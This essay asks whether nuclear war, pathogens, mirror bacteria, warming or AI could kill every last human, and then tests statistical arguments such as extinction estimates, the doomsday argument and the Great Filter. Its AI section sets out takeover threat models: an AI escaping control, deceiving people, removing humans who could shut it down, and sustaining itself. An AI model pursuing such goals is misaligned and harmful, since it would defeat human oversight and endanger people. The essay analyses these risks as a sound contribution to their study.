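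The first step in this chain of events is the least likely, because somebody would have to make the mirror organism. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pressing for a ban or strict limits. That is encouraging, but Ireland also reports that preventing the work is proving harder than one might expect.

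### Climate change

Analysts rarely say how much warming would kill everyone, but heat and humidity together set one physical limit. If a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads above about 35°C for several hours, sweating no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would start to cross this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that most of the places where people now live would cross it at 11 or 12°C. Later experiments suggest that the limit is somewhat lower than 35°C.

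Even 12°C of warming would not obviously cause extinction, because the calculation concerns the places where people live now. Survivors could move towards the poles, as Vermeer points out. Poor soils and months of winter darkness would make farming there hard, but it would not have to feed billions.

Reaching 12°C would also take a great deal of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which low clouds break up at about 1,300 parts per million, adding 8°C to the warming from the gas itself, for a total above 12°C. But the air now contains about 430 parts per million, and at the present rise of about 3 a year, reaching 1,300 would take nearly three centuries. The scientists who built the cloud model also warned that its uncertainties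 were large.

Ord and MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Other researchers reply that the worst cases are "dangerously unexplored" and that warming could make other dangers worse. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* points to early evidence that one abrupt change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, can set off others. This is a good reason to study extreme warming, but it doesn't explain how the heat would kill people in the coolest places left, which remains the weakest step in the argument that warming could cause extinction.

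Vermeer's team did find one way to make even those places uninhabitable. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. Of the RAND scenarios, this one most clearly contradicts the hypothesis that people are too dispersed to kill. But it would be an act of sabotage, with little connection to ordinary climate change. Somebody would have to run an enormous chemical industry for the purpose. The hardest part would be hiding it from international monitoring, since other people would have to intervene to survive if they found out.

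### Artificial intelligence

AI could worsen the dangers already described by helping people build weapons or by drawing governments into a war. That might make a catastrophe more likely, but it would not by itself kill the last survivors. An AI system that had escaped human control and was pursuing its own goals might kill them, because it could keep acting after most people were dead.

The argument that an AI would kill everyone does not depend on malice. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action could help a system achieve many different goals. People might then be an obstacle, since they could switch the system off or build a competitor. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that disassembling people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

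An AI might also kill people as a side effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system, indifferent to human survival, that reshapes the Earth's environment on a large scale. Factories and power plants that kept expanding could ruin farmland or heat the planet. The AI would not have to search for the last islanders, since it would be destroying the conditions they needed to live.

Many objections concern whether an AI would be able to kill everyone. The RAND study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the capacity to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without human maintainers. The fourth may be the hardest, because if enough people died, the power stations and data centres that an AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down, perhaps long before the last survivors were in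 any danger.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). But the article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, and AI is improving quickly, so the report's judgment gives limited reassurance about systems even a few years from now.

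The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that Vermeer's team asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone before taking control. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. It could also pay people to do physical work for it, or deceive them into doing it.

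This is a strong reply to the claim that killing everyone would be too difficult, but it does not show why an AI in control would want to do it. Hired humans also could not finish the task, because they would have to die too. At some point the AI would need machines that could do everything its human helpers had done.

The RAND study also concluded that extinction would be plausible in its scenarios only if someone intended it. That may be true of nuclear weapons, pathogens and potent greenhouse gases, the three methods the team examined. But the conclusion does not apply to the argument about side effects, which is more about runaway industry than weapons.

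People who take AI takeover seriously disagree about whether it would kill everyone. One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing people, so an AI that cared about them even slightly might spare them. The reply still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, partly because very fast industrial growth would wreck the human habitat. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says a takeover would probably kill a large share of people but is unlikely to cause extinction.

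Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that such a middle outcome would last. He argues that people would fight back if expanding industry were killing them, which would give the AI a reason to eliminate them, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. His argument is plausible if the survivors could do real damage. A few thousand people on a remote island probably could not, so an AI might leave them alone, at least until it wanted the island.

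Some writing about AI blurs the distinction between killing everyone and killing almost everyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for example, covers events that kill "all or almost all humans". Killing the last survivors is the hardest step in getting from nuclear war to extinction. The case for extinction by AI is weakest at earlier steps, which are whether a system would escape control, have a reason to remove people, and be able to maintain itself. If all three were true, the system could probably kill the remaining people too.

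### Which dangers could reach isolated survivors?

Hidden groups might be able to wait out a danger that kills billions quickly and then fades. To kill them too, a danger would have to persist everywhere or seek them out.

| Danger | Does it exist today? | What would help isolated survivors | Could it finish them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The weapons do | Uneven cooling that fades within about a decade | Very unlikely |
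| Engineered pathogen | No known pathogen both spreads easily enough and kills enough of those it infects | Keeping away from infected people | Probably only if someone carried it to them |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Resistant crops and animals, if there are any | Plausibly, if the bacteria spread through soil and food |
| Warming from carbon dioxide | Yes, but far below the extreme cases | Cooler land near the poles | Very unlikely |
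| Deliberate heating with stronger gases | The gases do, but not in the necessary amounts | Discovery before enough gas had built up | Plausibly, if nobody stopped it |
| AI beyond human control | Not with the ability to maintain itself without people | Its need for human labour, or its lack of interest in them | Plausibly, if it could do without people and had a reason |

Dangers might also combine. The RAND study notes that a determined attacker could use several methods together, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A war could also leave countries unable to contain a pandemic they would otherwise have controlled. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks combinations are among the more plausible routes to extinction from disease, but still calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats at once. For example, a nuclear winter and a plague would both kill enormous numbers of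 people in cities, but neither would do much to help the other reach a self-sufficient island that had closed its harbour.

The three dangers most able to reach such an island all depend on something nobody has yet built: a mirror organism, a vast secret gas industry, or an AI that can sustain itself without people. History therefore provides little evidence of how likely they are, and much of the disagreement about extinction is about what people will build next.

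## Is the chance small enough to ignore?

Some people who have tried to calculate the chance of extinction think that, for every danger except AI, it is so small that nobody should plan around it.

### Estimates close to zero

In 2024, Vasco Grilo put the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year until 2050. One might expect a higher figure from him, since he has worked as a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after disasters such as nuclear winter. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a figure about 600,000 times higher than his for roughly the same period.

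Grilo took the geometric mean of two estimates, which is the square root of their product. He got the first, about 6 in 10 billion per year, by multiplying a 1.3% chance per year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2% chance that the war then leaves the world unable to grow enough food, and a one in a million chance that the shortage kills everyone. He based the second, about 6 in 100 trillion, on the death tolls of past wars.

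In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo used records of combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 to estimate the chance that war would wipe out humanity. He doubled the figures to allow for civilians and divided them by the world's population. Even in the worst year, war killed only about 0.3% of humanity. He then fitted curves to the deadliest tenth of the years to show how much rarer years become at higher death tolls. Extending such a curve to a death toll of 100% gives a chance of extinction. Grilo tried 111 types of curve and used the median estimate from the 100 that fitted best.

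Most of these curves fall steeply beyond the worst year on record. That is reasonable up to a point, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

Grilo's estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and terrorist attacks are all below 1 in 10 trillion per year. His separate estimate for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) is 1 in 100,000 per year, more than a million times his figure for nuclear war. He reasons that species often die out when a new competitor arrives, and that advanced AI would resemble a new species more than a new weapon.

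A few tournament forecasters gave even lower odds than Grilo. Five of 157 put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at exactly zero, and ten of 161 gave zero for extinction from nuclear war. In their teams' notes on the nuclear question, some members argued that extinction was almost impossible because the warring countries would have to attack everyone everywhere, including people with no part in the war. Some isolated communities seemed almost certain to survive, and Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. Some forecasters added that even if a war doomed humanity in the long run, 5,000 people could survive until 2100 on what remained.

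That last reason depends on the tournament's deadline, and would not reassure anyone who cares about 2150. A forecast of zero also can't be literally right, because anyone who believed it should be willing to bet everything they own against a penny. These forecasters probably meant that the chance was too small to matter.

Grilo also argues that other people's estimates are so much higher because people tend to pick a number between 1% and 99% when they do not understand how an event would happen, even though the true chance could be far below 1%. The tournament's public survey supports him, since people gave far lower answers when the organizers asked for odds instead of a percentage. This is a good reason to distrust high guesses, but it does not show that the true chance is tiny.

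### What 200,000 years of survival show

Humanity's long survival is better evidence about the risk of natural extinction than any guess. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to estimate a limit on that risk. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). A species facing a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 its chance would be about one in a million. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

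Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be much lower. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, which is well within these limits.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same formula, surviving that long makes an extinction risk above about 2.8% per year unlikely, but our survival would be unsurprising whether the yearly risk were 1% or a trillionth of that. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so there is no record of surviving them.

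Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate how large the newer risks might be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But Grilo's numbers imply that only about one nuclear war in 24 million would cause extinction, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about how often nuclear war would cause extinction.

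One in a thousand looks high, given how many isolated communities a war would have to wipe out. But Grilo's estimate of a one in a million chance that a global food shortage kills everyone looks too low. He based it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, arguing that people without enough food would be about as vulnerable as an ordinary mammal. But that lifespan reflects a mammal's risk in an ordinary year, not during a worldwide famine. Luke Oman, one of the scientists who modelled nuclear winter, guessed a chance of extinction 10 to 100 times higher, though for a more severe winter than the mildest one that would cause Grilo's shortage.

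### Only survivors can look back

Anyone who studies the history of their own species belongs to one that survived, which can make the past look safer than it was. If a thousand planets had intelligent life, and half of them suffered a giant eruption that killed the intelligent species nine times out of ten, 500 species would never have had an eruption and 50 would have lived through one. Only 9% of the surviving species would find an eruption in their past, although eruptions struck 50% of the planets. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that observers tend to underestimate catastrophic risks for this reason.

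Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the effect could undermine their limits. They point out that if the risk were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly be those that did so quickly. Their scientists would look back on a short history, but ours look back on 200,000 years. In the simplest model, correcting for the effect raises the 1 in 14,000 limit by only about 20% and less than doubles the 1 in 87,000 limit.

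The record would be useless as evidence only if science always took nearly 200,000 years to appear. That seems unlikely. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing must depend partly on chance.

On wars, Grilo replies that survivorship bias hides only disasters that leave nobody to record them. A war that killed a fifth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, and there has been none since 1816. This is a good answer for wars because they vary in size, but it is much weaker for something like an AI takeover, which might have no smaller versions to serve as a warning.

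### Extending the curve of past wars

A more basic weakness of Grilo's estimate from past wars is that the deadliest tenth of his data covers only about 20 years, 12 of them during the two world wars. Many different curves fit so few points, but they give vastly different results when extended beyond them. Among the curves that fitted almost perfectly, some gave no chance of extinction and five gave more than 1% per year. The median of the best 100 is 6 in 100 trillion, but their mean is 0.13%, about 20 billion times higher.

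In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued for an estimate closer to the mean. He reasoned that if nobody knows which curve is right, even a small chance that a high-risk curve is right adds to the risk. Grilo answered that a few extreme curves dominate the mean. His average of the 33 best curves was about 1 in 10 trillion, and adding the next one raised it to 6 in a million.

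He is right to find that disturbing, but the median has the opposite fault, because it would stay the same even if the 49 most pessimistic curves all predicted certain extinction. A better method would weight each curve by how plausible it is, and the most extreme ones are not very plausible. If the risk had been above 1% per year since 1816, humanity would have had less than a 14% chance of surviving to the present.

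Stephen Clare's earlier estimate, which prompted Grilo's work, put the risk of extinction through war at about 1 in 8,000 per year. Grilo pointed out that the curves that give such a high risk imply that a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would have about a 15% chance of killing everyone. Clare found this persuasive and accepted that his estimate might be ten times too high. Even a tenth of his original estimate would be about 200 million times Grilo's estimate from past wars.

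Another commenter suggested testing the method on asteroids. Very few people have died from asteroid impacts in the past 200 years, so extrapolating from that record would give a negligible chance of an impact that killed a billion. Yet impacts large enough to disrupt photosynthesis worldwide happen about once every 15 million years, far more often than the method would suggest. Grilo replied that the war data include death tolls much closer to extinction. The worst year of war killed about one person in 330, while asteroids killed fewer than one in 10 million in every year of that period.

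That is a fair distinction, but a factor of 330 is still a long way to extend a curve based on 20 points. Weapons have also changed, and about a third of the data are from before 1900. Grilo answers that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries, despite better weapons. But he also accepts that nobody should estimate the danger from AI by counting deaths in car and factory accidents, because AI is a different kind of technology. Engineered pathogens may likewise be too different from rifles for past conflicts to show how many people they could kill.

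Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, told Grilo that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo agreed that his results could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. In a follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, he gave more weight to curves fitted only to the deadliest years, and again found an astronomically low risk.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

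A report that calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for the possibility that it is not:

Overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a trillion, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the model is right adds about one in a trillion to the overall risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten million times the model's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so the total would barely change if the model's estimate were a thousand times lower.

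A 1% chance of error is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Some physicists nevertheless give far smaller probabilities of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. The physics may well justify his confidence that the collider is safe, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

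An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the model's estimate. But when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, both are wrong only one time in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to 1 in 10 million. Such an argument exists for nuclear war, because the reasons to expect survivors in the Southern Hemisphere do not depend on the statistics of past wars. There is less independent support for a low risk from engineered pathogens, and less still for a low risk from mirror bacteria.

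This also answers Grilo's comparison to human height. He notes that the human body is very complicated, yet everyone can be sure that nobody will grow ten metres tall. But people have several separate reasons to be sure of that, including the strength of bone and the length of a human life, and do not have to rely on a curve of past heights.

The one-in-a-thousand figure in the example is itself a guess. If it were one in a million, the overall risk would be 1 in 100 million. Allowing for error therefore doesn't establish what the risk is, but it shows how much confidence a very low estimate requires. If Grilo's calculation for nuclear war has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall risk can be as low as his 6 in a trillion only if the risk when the calculation is wrong is still below about 6 in 10 billion.

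A critic objected to giving single numbers for events about which people know almost nothing. Grilo replied that a tiny mean estimate also limits the probability that the risk is high. If the mean is 1 in 10 billion, there can be at most a 10% chance that the true risk is above 1 in a billion, because a larger chance would by itself raise the mean above that figure. Likewise, a mean of 6 in a trillion allows at most a 1 in 170 million chance that the true risk is one in a thousand or more.

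The rule is correct, so nobody can consistently accept both Grilo's figure and the 1% chance of serious error in the example. But the rule does not determine which of the two to give up, and someone who finds the 1% believable should adopt a higher mean. The rule also applies only to an ordinary average, while Grilo's 6 in a trillion is the geometric mean of two numbers, one of which is a median. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is nearly 50 times higher.

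### How small risks add up

If the yearly risk is p and stays constant, the chance of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Source of the figure | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in a trillion | Grilo, nuclear war | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 170 million | 1 in 17 million |
| 1 in 870,000 | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, probable upper limit on natural risk | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
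| 1 in 100,000 | Grilo, AI | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 8,000 | Clare's earlier estimate, war | 1.2% | 12% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Stern Review's assumption, all causes | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that these risks stay the same for 10,000 years, which no one expects, so it is not a forecast. Grilo meant his AI figure to apply only until 2050. But the table shows that a risk most people would ignore in any one year can become serious over the centuries that a large settlement might take to build. Grilo's figure for nuclear war would remain tiny even then, so the way risk adds up over time is not enough by itself to refute his argument.

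Even physicists can forget that risks accumulate. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, one group calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth in ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million. They concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out the mistake. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, so the calculated limit would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

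### What counts as negligible

Kent also objected to calling 1 in 50 million a safe limit for the first ten years. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk that high would mean an average of 120 deaths, and few people would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. He calculated that the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in a quadrillion per year to match the standards governments apply to radiation, even without counting future generations.

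Others have been much less strict. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. That is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths in the population of 1945. Compton was trying to win a world war, which may explain why he would accept so much more risk. (His colleague Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up, and that the real risk was far lower.)

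If we weigh risks by multiplying the chance by the number of deaths, even a ridiculously small chance of a large enough disaster would seem to rule out almost any action. This objection is known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers it because the paper's own rule is that very large disasters deserve attention even at low probabilities, and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply works for AI, but it would not defend an argument that relied on a risk of 6 in a trillion.

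About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so Grilo's figure for extinction through nuclear war is equivalent to one death every 20 years, and his figure for extinction through AI is equivalent to 82,000 deaths every year. Someone who accepted all his numbers could reasonably ignore the first risk but not the second. They still couldn't ignore nuclear war itself, because his numbers imply about a 1 in 1,800 chance each year of a war that leaves the world short of food.

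Whether a risk is small enough to ignore also depends on what we would have to give up to reduce it. Physicists can leave a collider switched off and lose only some knowledge, so even a very small risk might be enough to stop them. Settling another planet would be far more expensive and would mainly benefit people not yet born. Someone who cared only about people alive today might therefore think a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year well worth reducing through treaties and laboratory safety, but not by building a city on Mars.

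## Do our place in history and the absence of visible aliens tell us the odds?

Several arguments estimate humanity's chances of survival without examining any particular danger. Some start from when in human history we live, and others from the fact that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. If any of these arguments worked, we could use it to check forecasts that otherwise rest largely on judgement.

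### Estimating survival from age alone

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later a Princeton astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He was no expert on East-West relations, but he reasoned that his visit came at no special moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it during the middle half of its existence. The wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that middle half, and a third as long at the end. As Gott recalled in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he told a friend that the wall had an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

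Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied the same reasoning to humanity, but with 95% confidence. If there is nothing special about the present, there is a 95% chance that it falls outside the first and last 2.5% of our species' existence. Since 2.5% is one-fortieth, at one extreme a fortieth of our history has passed and the future will be 39 times as long as the past. At the other extreme the future will be only a thirty-ninth as long. If *p* is the time that has passed and *f* is the time that remains, then

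p/39 < f < 39p, with 95% probability.

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so it should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

The same reasoning makes extinction in the next hundred years look unlikely. The chance that the future is shorter than some time *t* is t/(t + p). For a century, that is 100/200,100, or about 1 in 2,000, which is roughly a twentieth of the superforecasters' 1% estimate for 2100.

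The formula has done well in tests. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that it correctly predicted how much longer 295 of 313 world leaders would stay in office, with one case still open. But *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) shows that the formula's success depends on what it is applied to. Among Broadway shows that had already run for a while, the number of shows fell with length of run at about the rate the formula requires. The formula did badly for new shows, giving one that had been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, when the true figure was 78%. It fails completely for a radioactive nucleus, because the nucleus's age does not affect its chance of decaying in the next minute.

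Gott accepts that records of past lifetimes give better predictions where they exist, but nobody has such records for intelligent species. This lack of records would justify using his formula if we knew nothing else about our prospects, but we do know that the most worrying dangers are only decades old. As Olum points out, how long people took to develop the means of destroying themselves has little to do with how long they will survive afterwards.

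The answer also depends on whether one counts years, births or planets. If about 70 billion people have been born so far, the formula gives between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion births still to come. At the birth rate Olum uses, even the larger number would be reached within 19,000 years. Counting births therefore puts the chance that the last one comes within a century at about 17%, more than 300 times the estimate based on years. Counting planets, Gott infers a 50% chance that people will eventually be born on a second planet, because everyone so far was born on the first.

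Gott was most worried about the human spaceflight programme, which was 32 years old in 1993. The formula gave it between 10 months and 1,248 more years, so it could easily end long before our species does and leave everyone stranded on Earth. He concluded that human spaceflight should aim to improve our survival prospects by colonizing space. In 2007 he proposed a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, and wrote that even one colony "might as much as double" our long-term prospects. (That would require the colony and Earth to face largely separate dangers.)

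The philosopher Bradley Monton, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007), agreed that self-sufficient colonies should be a major priority and warned against treating such predictions as fate. The case for hurrying does not really depend on the formula, though. Governments often abandon expensive programmes, as Gott notes of China's voyages to Africa, so the chance to settle space may not last.

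### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the doomsday argument, a more pessimistic argument about how many people will ever live. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You draw number 7 from one of them without knowing which. That number is 100 times as likely to come from the small urn, so you should strongly suspect you drew from that one. The doomsday argument treats your place in the order of all human births as the number on the ball.

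Olum works through an example with about 60 billion births so far and two hypotheses. In the short future (S), 200 billion people will ever live, which at present birth rates means that humanity ends in about a thousand years. In the long future (L), 200 trillion people will ever live. The argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers, here everyone who ever lives. Your particular birth rank then has a probability of 1 in 200 billion if S is true and 1 in 200 trillion if L is true, so it is 1,000 times as likely under S. By Bayes' rule, the probability of S given your birth rank N is

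P(S | N) = P(S) / [P(S) + P(L)/1,000].

Someone who initially gave the short future a 1% chance should now give it a chance of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00099), or 91%. Someone who started at 10% should now be 99% sure.

The argument limits how many people will live, but humanity could still last a long time if few are born each year. With only a million births a year, even the short future would last another 140,000 years. The argument is therefore strongest against a populous future, especially one in which humanity settles space on a grand scale. Gott put the chance of colonizing the whole Galaxy at about one in a billion, because doing so would multiply the population about a billionfold and put everyone alive today among the first billionth of all people.

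The doomsday argument also has odd consequences. Olum imagines that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage Earth without killing everyone. People resolve to colonize space on a huge scale if and only if the star explodes. An explosion would then lead to a huge future population, which would make our early place in history very surprising. The argument therefore implies that the star will probably not explode. But a plan made on Earth cannot affect whether a star explodes, so the reasoning probably contains a mistake.

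Another difficulty is deciding who belongs in the urn, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The class could include only humans, or also chimpanzees or future machines. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, but they leave a formal treatment for later work.

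### Does existing at all count as evidence?

Olum's main reply to the doomsday argument is that you are more likely to exist if humanity has a long future, because more people would then live. The self-indication assumption makes this precise by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. In the example, the odds of S against L start at 1 to 99. L contains 1,000 times as many people, so your existence changes the odds to 1 to 99,000. Your birth rank then favours S by a factor of 1,000, which returns the odds to 1 to 99. The two effects cancel, so the chance of an early end depends only on the evidence about actual dangers.

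Whether this is right depends on how you think about people who might never have existed. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If you use self-sampling alone, treating yourself as a random pick from everyone who exists, you should be 99% sure of heads. If you also count your existence as evidence that more people were created, the chance of heads is 50%.

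Olum compares this with an experimenter who fills the rooms from a large pool of volunteers. If she chooses at random, being chosen is evidence for tails, and 50% is the right answer. If she promised to include you however the coin landed, you learn nothing from being chosen, and 99% is right. He thinks existence is like the random choice, because nobody was guaranteed to be born. That seems true, but the comparison also requires possible people to resemble a pool of volunteers, which is the point in dispute.

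The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known objection is a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts a universe with a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Few people would accept this reasoning. Olum is inclined to accept it, but suggests that a theory might deserve a lower starting probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. The experiment would then be worth running, but applying the same reduction to long human futures would bring back the doomsday argument.

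Leslie raised a different objection. Suppose a theory predicts that planets form only in one narrow part of the Galaxy, and astronomers then discover that we live there. This discovery should strongly support the theory. But under the self-indication assumption, the theory is still no more credible than a rival in which planets are everywhere, because the discovery only offsets the earlier penalty for predicting few observers. Olum accepts this result and admits that it is counterintuitive. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, which examines the assumption in detail, concludes that anyone who wants to reject the doomsday argument must find another way.

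### Doomsday with many civilizations

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) weaken the argument in another way in *Universal Doomsday*. They suppose that the self-indication assumption is false, although they disagree about whether it is, and that the universe contains many civilizations. Some die out early, while others spread to other planets and end up with R times as many people. A randomly chosen person is then more likely to belong to any given long-lived civilization than to any given short-lived one. This cancels the low chance of being among the long-lived civilization's earliest members, so the original doomsday argument fails.

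A milder argument takes its place. If long-lived civilizations were common, most people would live in one that had already grown large. We do not, which suggests that long-lived civilizations are rare and that ours will probably not become one.

If a fraction *f* of civilizations are long-lived, and each has R times as many people as a short-lived one, the chance that a random person belongs to the early period of a civilization is 1/[1 + f(R − 1)]. Gerig and colleagues start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *f* between 0 and 1 as equally likely and so gives our civilization a 50% chance of long survival. Updating on the fact that we live in the early period lowers that chance to approximately 1/ln R, or about 7% if R is one million. The original doomsday argument would reduce the same 50% to about one in a million.

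A civilization probably faces several threats. If there are N independent ones, with a uniform prior for the fraction of civilizations that survive each, the average chance of surviving any one threat is a half. The chance of surviving them all is therefore 2⁻ᴺ before the update. Afterwards it is approximately N!/(ln R)ᴺ, provided that ln R is much larger than N. With R at one million, the exact formula gives these results:

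| Independent threats | Chance of long survival before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.02% |

These alarming figures depend on the first column of probabilities, which assumes that we know nothing about each danger. Nobody who has studied asteroids thinks they have an even chance of ending a civilization before it can spread. The result also depends on how one divides up the dangers. Counting nuclear and biological war as separate threats would halve the chance of survival even before the update, although the world would be no different.

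Other priors give very different results. Gerig and colleagues try two priors for the number of threats, which start with nearly the same chance of survival. After the update, one gives a chance of about 2% and the other about 4 in a million. The second falls further because it puts more weight on there being a great many threats, and the update increases that weight.

Gerig and colleagues recommend that humanity devote considerable resources to averting known threats and colonizing space. That may be good advice, but their calculation is not evidence that colonization would protect us. They assume that the long-lived civilizations are the ones that spread, so their model cannot show whether spreading causes long survival or results from it.

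In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) offers a version of the doomsday argument meant to hold whether or not one accepts the self-indication assumption. He estimates the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% per year, or 18% over a century, close to the figure from counting births. Gerig and colleagues hold instead that the assumption cancels the argument completely.

### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The Galaxy has more than 100 billion stars. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) describes a calculation that found probes from a single civilization could cross the Galaxy in about 650,000 years. That is a tiny part of the Galaxy's age, yet we see no sign of other civilizations. This apparent conflict is the Fermi paradox.

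The economist Robin Hanson turned it into an argument about survival. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the visible universe:

1. a suitable star system
2. molecules that reproduce
3. simple cells
4. complex cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonization

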